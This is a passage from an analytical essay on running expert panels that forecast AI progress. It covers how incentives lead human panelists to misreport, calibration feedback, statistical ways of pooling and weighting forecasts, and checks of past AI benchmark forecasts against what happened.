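In some ways the students had an easier task than AI experts do. They could copy the right answer from the screen, while an expert has to form a belief about, say, the best FrontierMath score in 2028, and may have only a vague one. The students' second and third guesses, which they had to work out, are a better comparison. Showing the payoffs had similar but smaller effects on these guesses. When the correct answer was somewhat away from 50%, the Information group answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the No Information group.

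Experts may also be better at mathematics, but it's unclear how much that would reduce their misreporting. Danz and colleagues gave participants a short test of whether they stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. High scorers misreported less than others in the Calculator group but not in the Information and No Information groups, so being able to follow the algebra may not help panelists who don't try to work through it.

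The payments differ more. A student in the Information group saw what each answer was worth before submitting it, and most of what she could earn beyond her show-up fee depended on those answers. A LEAP expert receives a flat fee, may win a prize later, and has a professional reputation that matters more than either. She is most like a student in the No Information group, which is reassuring. But if the organisers added visible payments for each forecast to encourage accuracy, they might create a problem the panel doesn't yet have.

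Testing experts directly is hard because few volunteer. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a version of the experiment for people attending a conference. Participants would forecast UK National Lottery results, whose odds anyone can calculate, instead of draws from urns. Lehmann hoped for 140 participants but got eight.

The organisers of an existing panel could do better by adding three questions with known odds to one wave, showing the payoff table to a random half of the panelists, and comparing the two halves' answers. With about 170 experts in each half, a difference as large as the one in Pittsburgh would be obvious, and the results would be available the same day.

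### Learning from repeated contests

If only the best forecaster wins, a panelist can learn to exaggerate much faster than she could learn to be honest. Suppose two panelists both believe an event is 70% likely, and one reports 71% to beat the other's 70%. She wins 70% of the time instead of half. After only about 21 such contests, her win rate would be two standard errors above 50%. She could learn this within a year if the panel gave a prize for every question.

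Panelists learn much more slowly from an annual prize. In an earlier example, exaggeration raised a panelist's chance of winning from 4% to 12%. To see that difference in her own results, she would have to exaggerate in almost a hundred contests and report honestly in as many more. But she can also learn from other people's results. If half of a large panel exaggerated in that example, about three in four winners would be exaggerators. Publishing the winner's forecasts as a model would then spread the habit after a single year.

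Some people, such as Andrew Landgraf in his basketball entry, need no experience to misreport, and the online workers in Gao and colleagues' experiment needed little. We can't tell from either case how quickly AI experts would learn to misreport, because Landgraf was an unusually sophisticated contestant and the workers played one simple game many times.

Experts could learn to make extreme forecasts under rank scoring faster than students, because they understand incentives, or slower, because a reputation for wild forecasts would hurt them. Organisers who score by rank can check each year whether forecasts on comparable questions have become more extreme, and whether the private forecasts of panelists who aren't competing have moved in the same way.

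### Learning to judge and learning to play

Any record of scores mixes two kinds of learning. A panelist can learn to judge probabilities better, for example by finding that the events she calls 80% likely happen only 70% of the time. She can also learn to exploit the payment scheme, by finding that she earns more when she reports something other than her belief.

A panelist can learn from her scores how accurate her beliefs are, or which reports the scoring scheme rewards. Under a proper scoring rule, only the first lesson is correct. If reporting 70% whenever she believed 80% would have scored better over a long record, her beliefs were too confident and she should change them. Under a prize for the best score, she may find that reporting 95% wins more often than reporting 80%, but that isn't evidence about the events. If she confuses the two lessons, she may come to believe her own exaggerations.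 Flat pay has an underrated advantage here, because she has no scheme to learn and can use all of her experience to improve her judgment.

People seem able to learn good judgment. The Good Judgment Project, the research team behind the original superforecasters, won a series of forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list training in probabilistic reasoning among five reasons for the team's success. The others were finding talented people, putting forecasters in teams, grouping the best together, and combining forecasts well.

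The training was an interactive module with questions to check that forecasters had understood. It taught them to look first at how often similar events had happened, then at the details of the case, and to compare several sets of similar events. It also taught them to average estimates when they had several from polls, models or experts, to imagine possible futures, to draw decision trees and to resist overconfidence. None of this concerned how to maximize scores under the scoring rule or required forecasters to wait for an outcome.

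Mellers and colleagues list feedback among the promising ways to improve probability judgments, citing a 1992 study by Benson and Önkal as an example. Their own forecasters got plenty of feedback, since the tournaments asked about more than 500 events over four years. The forecasters who updated their beliefs most often were the most accurate, and no other behaviour predicted accuracy as well. This doesn't prove that practice made them better, because people who are good at forecasting may enjoy it more and return to it more often. Superforecasters stayed accurate year after year, which shows that they had skill but doesn't show how they acquired it.

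Forecasters did seem to learn to make finer distinctions over time. The average forecaster used 22 different probabilities in the tournament's second year and 30 in each of the next two. Fine distinctions improved accuracy, at least for the best forecasters, since superforecasters' answers became significantly less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest ten percentage points.

Danz and colleagues, who studied students, conclude nearly the opposite. They doubt that people hold exact probabilities and suggest asking less precise questions, such as whether an event's chance is above or below 30%, so that the incentives can be simpler and stronger. Both conclusions may be right for the people studied. A panel that includes superforecasters should let them answer to the nearest percentage point, even if a newcomer's 63% means little more than "somewhat likely".

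No single panelist could have discovered the value of finer-grained forecasts from her own results. Rounding to the nearest ten moves a forecast by at most five points, an error that would take more than a thousand questions to notice at 80%. The Good Judgment Project could detect the error because it had many forecasters and hundreds of events. A panel on AI milestones has too few events, even with many forecasters. If 339 experts answer 30 questions, the organisers have over 10,000 forecasts but only 30 outcomes.

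### Telling panelists that honesty pays

Panelists gain experience so slowly that organisers need substitutes for it. The easiest is to tell panelists that they will do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. In the Pittsburgh experiment, this statement alone produced more truthful reports than the same statement accompanied by full details of the payoffs. Healy and Kagel also recommend the statement, and they recommend explaining the payments only in the instructions.

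Danz and colleagues are uneasy about asking people to respond to incentives they can't see, and some experts would feel the same and want to check the claim. Organisers could describe the rule in words, which in the Description group raised false reports only slightly, from 21.7% to 24.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. They could put the formula and proof on a separate page for anyone who is interested. Few may be, since only one of the 60 participants in the No Information group asked for full details when offered them after the experiment.

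The statement has to be true of the payment scheme in use. It is true of a proper score paid in small amounts and of an ELF lottery held separately for each question, but not of a prize for the best score. Under flat pay, organisers should just say that payment doesn't depend on the answers and that they want to know what panelists believe.

It also isn't clear that paying for accuracy is worth the trouble of explaining how the payment works. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a research blog's account of an experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports that such payments, despite their theoretical advantages, did not always produce better data than asking people without paying for accuracy. Payment may still help with questions about AI, most of which take research.

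### Payoff calculators

A calculator lets a panelist enter her belief and see that no other report does better. In the Pittsburgh study, providing one worked better than showing the payoffs alone, and the pull to the centre disappeared. But when the odds were not 50%, two in five answers were still false, about twice the rate among people who saw no payoffs.

Healy and Kagel's chats suggest that a calculator can do harm when people use the payoffs to look for an answer they don't have. Of the 61 pairs paid by the binarized rule, 16 experimented with the payoffs, nearly always on harder questions or questions of opinion. One pair was estimating how likely it was that people at a prestigious university would know the capital of Australia. They began at 90%, considered going higher, and settled on 100% because it seemed to give the best chance of winning.

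People often feel unsure about AI milestones, so panelists might be tempted to do the same. A calculator belongs on the page that explains the scoring, where it can persuade a doubtful expert that honesty is best, rather than next to the box where she types her forecast.

### Practice questions

Practice questions can resolve much faster than AI milestones. Panelists could give probabilities for general-knowledge statements, such as whether one country has a larger population than another, and see each answer immediately. At 30 seconds each, 64 questions would take 32 minutes, less than the median expert spends on a LEAP survey. All 256 would take a little over two hours.

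Such practice teaches panelists how sure they should feel before writing "80%". It can't teach them how fast AI is advancing, and the skill may not carry over fully. A panelist who learns to be cautious when estimating countries' populations may remain overconfident about her own field, where she has a theory to defend. Organisers should mix in questions about AI that resolve within weeks, or about past results that few panelists would remember, such as how much a particular model improved on the previous record. They can then check whether calibration on the practice set predicts calibration on the panel's real questions.

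The Feedback group got worse over ten rounds of quick practice, though what its members saw after each round was their chance of winning a prize. This suggests that after a set of practice questions, panelists should see how often they were right at each level of confidence, and nothing about money.

### Feedback on calibration

The same applies to feedback on real forecasts. A panelist who sees her rank learns whom she beat, which after 30 outcomes is largely luck, and is encouraged to think about rivals. A calibration record is more useful to her. It might show that she gave about 80% to ten events and that six of them happened.

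A panelist also needs fewer outcomes to check her calibration than to compare scores. A report of 80% scores better than one of 70% only if the events happen more than 75% of the time, so comparing scores requires measuring that frequency to within five points, which is why she needs 256 questions. To measure it to within ten points, she needs only 64. Gross overconfidence shows up in even fewer outcomes. Someone whose "90%" events happen 60% of the time should expect four misses in ten such forecasts. A calibrated forecaster would have four or more only about 1% of the time.

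Small errors are harder to identify, and a panelist who takes every number in her record at face value may correct a fault she doesn't have. If her 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, there is still a 12% chance that six or fewer of ten such events happen. If she reacted by reporting 60% from then on, her expected Brier score would rise by 0.04 per question, four times the increase from reporting 70%.

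Organisers can help a panelist avoid overcorrecting by showing her what chance alone would produce and suggesting a smaller correction. Suppose six of her ten forecasts at 80% came true. One way to calculate the correction is to add 40 imaginary forecasts at 80%, of which 32 came true. That gives 38 out of 50, so she should read her "80%" as about 76%. The imaginary forecasts matter less as her record grows. Their number is a matter of judgment, and organisers could base it on how much calibration varied among forecasters in past tournaments.

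A panel like LEAP would probably learn more from half an hour of training and practice before the first wave, followed by a private calibration record once a year, than from monthly scores. Paying every expert for that half hour at LEAP's usual rate of about $3.80 a minute would cost roughly $39,000, less than one extra wave.

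## Combining the panel's forecasts

Readers usually want a single number from a panel, but combining the same answers with different formulas can give results that differ by a factor of two. For example, five panelists might put the chance of a milestone at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%.

### Four formulas for the same answers

The *median* is the middle forecast, 20%. The *mean* is their sum divided by five, 31%.

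The *geometric mean of odds* first turns each probability *p* into odds, p ÷ (1 − p). The five odds are 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.667 and 4. Their product is 0.0039, and its fifth root is 0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the *log-odds*) gives the same result.

*Extremizing* pushes a combined forecast away from 50%. The average log-odds here is −1.11. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives −1.66, or a probability of 16%.

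| Formula | Combined forecast | Brier score if the milestone arrives | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 31% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Extremized by 1.5 | 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |

Whether or not the milestone arrives, the mean forecast scores better than the panelists do on average, by exactly the variance of their forecasts. The five panelists' Brier scores average 0.55 if the milestone arrives and 0.17 if it doesn't, and the mean's score is 0.07 lower in each case. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends results on averaging from squared error to a large family of scores, including the main ones for whole distributions. The median has no such guarantee, and here it scores worse than the panelists' average if the milestone arrives.

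The median's advantage is that one strange answer barely affects it. If the lowest panelist says 0.1% instead of 5%, the median stays at 20% and the mean falls by one point, but the geometric mean of odds drops from 25% to 13%. A single answer of 0% would make that geometric mean zero, so organisers who pool odds need to limit how extreme an answer can be.

When panelists divide 100% among several outcomes, the median probabilities may not add up to 100%. If three panelists divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70, the medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to only 50%. Murphy and colleagues report averages instead of medians for LEAP's two questions of this kind.

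### What panelists know in common

Which of these formulas is best depends on how much of the panelists' evidence is the same. If all five had said 70% because they had read the same report and drawn the same conclusion from it, the combined forecast should be 70%. But if each had started at 50% and reached 70% by running her own independent test, each test would have multiplied the odds by 7/3. Five such tests together multiply the odds by 69, so the combined forecast should be 98.6%.

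Extremizing is a compromise between these cases. A factor of 1 suits fully shared evidence, and a factor of 5 suits five panelists whose evidence is all private. A factor of 1.5 would turn the 70% into 78%. Panelists share private evidence during revision rounds, so organisers should extremize less after a discussion.

Pushing away from 50% also assumes that every panelist started at 50%. Suppose two panelists know that only 5% of milestones of a certain kind arrive on time, and each has found separate evidence that raises her forecast to 20%. Together, their evidence supports a forecast of 54%, but extremizing by 1.5 would instead lower their forecast to 11%. Panelists have no agreed starting point for most AI milestones, so organisers often can't tell which way to push.

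Organisers could use past results to choose a formula for combining forecasts if they had enough of them. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, start from the premise that such formulas have to be estimated from past experience. The Good Judgment Project, which extremized its forecasts, had more than 500 events to learn from. In the example with five different forecasts, moving from 25% to 16% improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is below about 20%. Even if 16% were exactly right, organisers would need about 270 independent outcomes like this one before they could expect the improvement to reach two standard errors, which would take nine years at 30 outcomes a year.

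Members of a panel forecasting AI milestones mostly see the same benchmark results and company announcements, and they disagree mainly about what these imply. There is therefore little basis for extremizing their combined forecast.

### From quantiles to one distribution

Murphy and colleagues turn the panelists' 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for a quantity into a single distribution in three steps:

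1. They fit a smooth curve to each panelist's three values. They use a beta distribution if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, as percentages do, and a gamma distribution if it has only one, as investment does.
2. They choose the curve whose own percentiles come closest to the panelist's, measured by squared distance.
3. They mix the curves. In effect, they pick a panelist at random, draw a value from her curve, and repeat this many times. Panelists with larger survey weights come up more often.

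Combining the panel's forecasts produces a *pooled distribution*. For the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, half of the pooled probability lies between 7.3% and 34.6%.

Half of each panelist's probability lies outside the range she gave, so the choice of curve largely determines the shape of the tails. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails. A beta or gamma curve may not pass through all three of a panelist's values. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* replaces the gamma curves of earlier analyses with more flexible ones that match each respondent's answers exactly. Organisers could also ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles, which would make the tails depend less on the choice of curve.

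The variance of a pooled distribution has two parts, which add up exactly:

total variance = average of the panelists' own variances + variance of the panelists' means.

If one expert's curve has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and another's has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, the average of their variances is (25 + 100) ÷ 2 = 62.5. The variance of their means is 10² = 100, because each mean is 10 away from the average of 20. Disagreement between the experts then accounts for 100 ÷ 162.5, or about 62%, of the total variance.

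Across all of LEAP's questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. If the experts agreed on the mean for each question but each stayed just as unsure, the variance would fall by about half and the standard deviation by about 30%. The split doesn't show whether either part is the right size. For example, if experts are overconfident, the measured uncertainty within forecasters is too small.

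The split between experts' own uncertainty and disagreement among them varies with the question and the date. For AI-assisted work hours, the pooled standard deviation grows from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030, while the share of the variance due to experts' own uncertainty falls from 65% to 53%. For the share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement accounts for 59% of the variance for 2027 and 52% for 2040.

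In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts under different scenarios of AI progress. They concluded that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how fast AI will advance. A panel that published only its timelines would leave out most of that disagreement.

### What a median of medians hides

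The headline figure for most LEAP questions is the median of the experts' medians. Suppose the five numbers from the start of this section, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, are instead five experts' median forecasts of a benchmark score, and each expert's 25th and 75th percentiles are two points below and above their median. The median of the 25th percentiles is then 18, and the median of the 75th percentiles is 22. Reporting "20, with a range of 18 to 22" would describe the middle expert accurately but hide that the experts disagree by up to 75 points.

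LEAP's real answers show a milder version of this. For work hours in 2030, the experts' median 25th and 75th percentiles are 19 points apart, while the pooled range is 27 points wide.

The pooled distribution isn't always the better forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that mixing well-calibrated forecasts this way produces a miscalibrated one, because the pool adds the panelists' disagreement to their average uncertainty. The extra width makes the pool's range too wide if the panelists' own ranges were already about right, but it may help if they were overconfident.

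For dates, organisers must also decide whether to average the years or the probabilities. If one expert is sure that a milestone will arrive in 2030 and another is sure of 2050, averaging the years gives 2040, which neither thinks possible. Averaging the probabilities gives a 50% chance of each year. AI Impacts chose the median of the respondents' probability curves, partly because the result is the same whether the median is taken over years or probabilities, though the author was "quite uncertain" which method is best.

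The choice of method hardly mattered in at least one case. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson fitted a gamma curve to each of a set of AGI forecasts and combined the curves by the geometric mean of odds. The results, such as a 59% chance of AGI by 2050, were similar to those from a different method.

### Weighting panelists by their records

When few outcomes are known, giving more weight to panelists who have been right before can easily make the combined forecast worse.

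If two panelists make independent errors, typically 10 points for one and 20 for the other, the expected squared error of their equally weighted average is 125 squared points. If the organisers know who is better, the best weights are 80% and 20%, and the error falls to 80. If they give the larger weight to the worse panelist by mistake, it rises to 260. The loss from choosing wrongly is three times the gain from choosing correctly, so these weights help only if the organisers identify the better panelist more than 75% of the time. This threshold is the same for any two sizes of error.

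If the events are close to 50–50, the better panelist has the better Brier score about 66% of the time after ten resolved questions, 73% after 20 and 77% after 30. Weighting by record therefore makes the combined forecast worse, on average, until about 25 questions have resolved, even though one panelist's errors are twice the other's. If the panelists differed less in skill, or if outcomes shared a cause, it would take more questions for weighting by record to help. Weights closer to equal, such as 60% and 40%, would reduce the loss of accuracy.

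The *classical model*, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, gets around the wait for outcomes by using *seed questions*. These come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe it as the best-known method of its kind. Each expert gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every seed question, and sometimes the 25th and 75th as well. The organisers then calculate two scores:

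- The *calibration score* compares where the outcomes fell with where they should have fallen. About 5% should lie below her 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% above her 95th percentile. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
- The *information score* is higher for narrower ranges.

An expert's weight is the product of the two, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight at all.

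To calculate the calibration score, the organisers compare *s*, the share of outcomes that fell in each band, with *p*, the share that should have. With N seed questions, they add up s × ln(s ÷ p) over the bands, multiply by 2N, and look up the result in a chi-square table, a standard table for judging such mismatches.

These weights are also unstable. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and one outcome falls below her range, four fall in each middle band and one falls above her range. Her calibration score is 0.83. If one outcome from the upper middle band had landed above her range instead, her score would be 0.31 and her weight would fall by more than half. With 20 seed questions in the same proportions, moving one outcome in this way lowers the score from 0.62 to 0.27.

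An expert's weight may also depend partly on which measure of statistical accuracy the organisers choose. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures, including the chi-square test, to 6,864 estimates from 49 studies that used the classical model. The measures differed in how sensitive they were to simulated biases.

The classical model assumes that experts don't learn during the test. An expert who saw her first four outcomes fall outside her ranges would widen the next ones, so her score would not accurately measure either her old habits or her new ones. Organisers should collect all the answers to the seed questions before revealing any outcomes. Experts can then use the same questions for calibration practice.

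LEAP's public sample offers a test of how much such weights would change the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues had earlier records for 832 members of the public, each based on 24 questions about events less than six months away. They split these people into two equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' answers on 68 LEAP forecasts. The groups did not differ significantly on half of the forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. Across questions, the correlation between past accuracy and the forecast ranged only from −0.2 to 0.27, so giving the better forecasters more weight would probably have made little difference to most results. The comparison doesn't show whose AI forecasts will prove more accurate, and 24 questions are too few to sort people reliably.

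Weighting forecasters was easier in geopolitical tournaments. The Good Judgment Project gave extra weight to forecasters who had been accurate and who updated often, and because its questions resolved every few weeks, it could soon check whether the weights were helping.

### Small groups chosen for skill

Organisers can average only the best-scoring panelists' forecasts instead of giving everyone a different weight. In a hypothetical panel of 340, half have typical errors of 10 points and half have errors of 20, on events close to 50–50. After 20 questions, the 17 people with the best scores would on average include only about seven from the better half. Larger errors produce more extreme scores, both good and bad, so lucky panelists from the worse half would take many of the top places. If the organisers kept the best-scoring 170 people instead, about two-thirds would come from the better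 half. After 100 questions, even the top 17 would be mostly people from the better half.

In this example the errors are independent, so the average of all 340 would beat either selection. Choosing a small group is worthwhile when the weaker forecasters share a bias that averaging can't remove. This may explain why averaging about the top 5% of entrants worked best in the contests used to test WOMAC. Those contests had many casual entrants, whereas a panel of invited experts has fewer people to screen out. Organisers who want a small group could choose it sooner by also measuring how close each panelist's forecasts are to the other panelists'.

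With fewer than 30 outcomes, equal weights are the safest choice for the headline forecast. Organisers can also calculate a skill-weighted forecast and check which is more accurate as questions resolve.

### Using what panelists expect of one another

If all the panelists have seen the same evidence, averaging their forecasts counts it once for each of them. Asking panelists to predict one another's answers can show how much of their forecasts comes from this shared evidence.

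Suppose every panelist has read a public analysis that points to a benchmark score of 20, has done some research of her own, and gives the two equal weight. Their forecasts average 30, and their predictions of the panel's average come to 25. A panelist's best guess about her colleagues' private research is her own forecast, so she expects them to report something halfway between the public figure and her own forecast. Since 25 is halfway between 20 and 30, the organisers can work out that the public figure is 20. The private research must then average 40, because 30 is halfway between 20 and 40. In a large panel, 40 is a far better estimate than 30, which gives half its weight to one public analysis.

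In practice, the organisers wouldn't know how much weight panelists gave to each source. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, propose a method that doesn't require this. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

1. Every panelist gives her probability, and the organisers average these. Say the average is 38%.
2. At least two panelists with different probabilities also predict that average. Say one who believes 50% predicts 25%, and one who believes 10% predicts 13%.
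3. The organisers work out what the average would be if the answer were yes (*x*) and if it were no (*y*). The predictions imply that 0.5x + 0.5y = 25% and 0.1x + 0.9y = 13%, so x = 40% and y = 10%.
4. The actual average of 38% is much closer to 40% than to 10%, so the method concludes that the answer is yes, even though the average panelist thinks it unlikely.

With more panelists, organisers can fit a straight line relating each panelist's prediction to their belief. The line's values at beliefs of 100% and 0% are x and y.

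Chen and colleagues prove that in a large population this method finds the truth under fairly weak conditions, even if individuals are badly mistaken, as long as their errors don't add up to too much. No formula that uses only people's own probabilities can do that without strong assumptions. The older "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted, is guaranteed to work only when there are two possible answers. In an experiment in which people forecast price ranges for NFTs (digital collectibles), the new method was more accurate than both the surprisingly popular method and majority voting.

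Distant AI milestones fit the method's conditions poorly. The proof requires most panelists' information to be nearly independent given the true answer. Chen and colleagues say this would be a bad assumption for people who all rely on the same few noisy news sources. The method also assumes that the panel's collective knowledge is enough to determine the answer. Whether AI reaches a milestone by 2040 may depend on discoveries that nobody has made. In that case, even perfect knowledge of today's evidence would not settle the question, but the method would still return a firm yes or no.

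It is also sensitive to panelists' mistakes in predicting their colleagues' forecasts. If the panelist who believes 50% had predicted an average of 40% instead of 25%, x would be 74% and y would be 6%, and the same data would point to "no".

For a panel forecasting AI milestones, panelists' predictions of the panel's average forecast are more useful as a warning. If these predictions are consistently below the actual average, many panelists may be understating their own forecasts to stay near a figure they think everyone else accepts.

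### Forecasts that have gone stale

Organisers of a continuous tournament can give more weight to recently updated forecasts. This doesn't work for a panel that meets in waves, because all its current forecasts are equally old.

A panel's average can barely move even when many panelists change their forecasts substantially. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, the experts' average had risen by only 0.2 of a level. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% had moved up by more than a full level and 11% had moved down by more than one. Old answers may therefore still give a tolerable average while misrepresenting about a quarter of the panelists. If a panelist misses a round, organisers shouldn't reuse her previous answer as if it were current.

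Forecasts age in partly predictable ways. In the earlier example, Ana gave a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 75% chance by the end of 2030. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2027, her figures imply a 64% chance by the end of 2030, because (75 − 30) ÷ (100 − 30) = 0.64. Ben's chance for 2030 falls from 30% to 26%, and the mean of the two falls from 52.5% to 45%. If organisers asked for several dates, they can make this correction without a new survey, provided they label the result as their own calculation.

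They can make a similar correction when a new record rules out part of someone's forecast. If a panelist gave a 40% chance that the year's longest METR time horizon would be under three hours, and a model then exceeds three hours in May, that 40% drops to zero. Her new median should be at least her old 70th percentile, which splits the remaining 60% in half. It should probably be higher still, because an early record also suggests that progress is faster than she thought.

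An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that, when news should change everyone's odds by the same factor, the organisers get the same result whether they update each forecast or only the combined one. If the news should double everyone's odds, for example, the five original panelists' geometric mean rises from 25% to 40% either way. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, updating each forecast gives 41%, while updating only the combined forecast gives 47%.

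When the news is harder to interpret, organisers can ask 50 randomly chosen panelists to answer again, for about $1,500 at LEAP's rates. Adding the average change in those panelists' answers to the whole panel's last mean gives a better estimate than publishing the 50 new answers alone, because it doesn't depend on whether the sample happened to contain more optimists.

### Adjusting for who answered

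LEAP weights its experts so that, as a group, they resemble the people it invited. It does this by *raking*, a standard method in opinion polling. The organisers adjust the weights until one trait, such as age, matches its target, then do the same for the next trait. Each adjustment disturbs the earlier ones, so they keep cycling through the traits until the weights settle.

Murphy and colleagues weight the panel by raking on age, experience, gender, continent, education, effective altruism ties and employment at a top AI lab, and give the four fields of expertise equal weight. In the first wave, the weighting cut the share of experts with effective altruism ties to 12%, slightly below the target, and doubled the share from top labs to 16%. An expert from a top lab therefore counted, on average, about twice as much as one from elsewhere.

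In all three waves, the median effect on the experts' forecasts was zero, and the middle half of the effects lay between −0.09 and +0.01 standard deviations of the individual forecasts. The largest effect was −0.38 standard deviations, which would be almost ten percentage points on a question with a standard deviation of 25 points, so organisers still need to check each question separately.

Reweighting the panel will probably have little effect unless the groups disagree a lot. If experts with ties to effective altruism gave forecasts ten points higher than the rest, cutting their share from 28% to 12% would lower the mean by only 1.6 points. Weighting on that one trait also reduces precision somewhat, making 100 experts about as informative as 89 unweighted ones.

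Raking estimates what the invited experts would have said if they had all replied, which is useful to a policymaker who wants to know what the field thinks. It doesn't make the forecast more likely to be right, which is the purpose of weighting by accuracy.

### What to publish beside the headline

Organisers should choose the formula for the headline forecast before they see the answers. Otherwise they could pick whichever of 16%, 20%, 25% and 31% made the best story, and they would have too few outcomes to show that another formula was better. AI Impacts argues that earlier reports of its surveys left room for selective interpretation because they gave no single headline result. It finds that the dates for automating tasks have been reported far more widely than the much later dates for automating occupations.

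For most questions, the median is a sensible headline figure because it is easy to explain and a few people can't easily move it. The mean is better when probabilities must add up to 100%. Alongside the headline figure, organisers should report the date of the wave, the number of people who answered, and whichever of the mean or median they didn't use. They should also report the unweighted figure and, for repeated questions, the change among people who answered both times.

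The spread matters most. LEAP's charts show the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the experts' median forecasts, with a note that these are not confidence intervals. For its question on work hours, a short summary might read:

The median expert expects generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030. A quarter of experts expect 9% or less, and a quarter expect 30% or more. Combining each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement among experts gives a 50% range of 7% to 35%. Disagreement accounts for 47% of the variance.

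Publishing the individual forecasts without names would let readers try other formulas for combining them. In a small field, organisers should first remove details such as employer and age, which could still identify a panelist.

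## Checking a panel's record

Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. But the evidence comes from few questions, and one surprise about the pace of progress could explain most of the misses.

### The 2022 tournament

On 2 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of the 38 resolved questions from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It highlighted four on AI. Three concerned the best scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

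| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters, but they still gave three of the four outcomes a chance of 25% or less. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, they had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030.

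How bad the forecasts look depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' figures imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures imply about 1 in 500. If a single burst of progress would produce all four, the chance could be as high as the chance of the least likely outcome, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

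Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

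Across all resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

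Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. It may have beaten the no-change formula, but there was no sign that it beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks fit neither description, so a good average score across all 38 questions is weak evidence of how well someone forecasts AI.

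### LEAP's forecasts so far

Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert expected a best score of 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who writes about AI, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had forecast 97% for 2030 and was more bullish than most. The official result may be lower than 94% because LEAP's rule specifies the version of the benchmark from before Epoch AI corrected its errors. But unless the old errors make a very large difference, AI passed the median expert's forecast more than four years early.

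Within weeks of the survey, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030. Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, so these scores may come from different sets of problems. The Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if models do worse on later sets.

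Counting only the best score makes luck more important, especially when a set has just 15 problems. Suppose six models each have a 20% chance of solving any one problem, and all results are independent. The chance that at least one model solves five or more (at least 33%) is about 66%, and the chance that at least one solves eight or more (at least 53%) is about 2.5%. The experts therefore probably underestimated progress, but the first result after the survey was weak evidence of how much.

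The question about METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 is still open. METR's May figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes is already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute. A rise of only about 20 more minutes in the almost eight months after that would also make the medians for experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours) too low. Todd forecast six hours, and in late October he thought that was on track.

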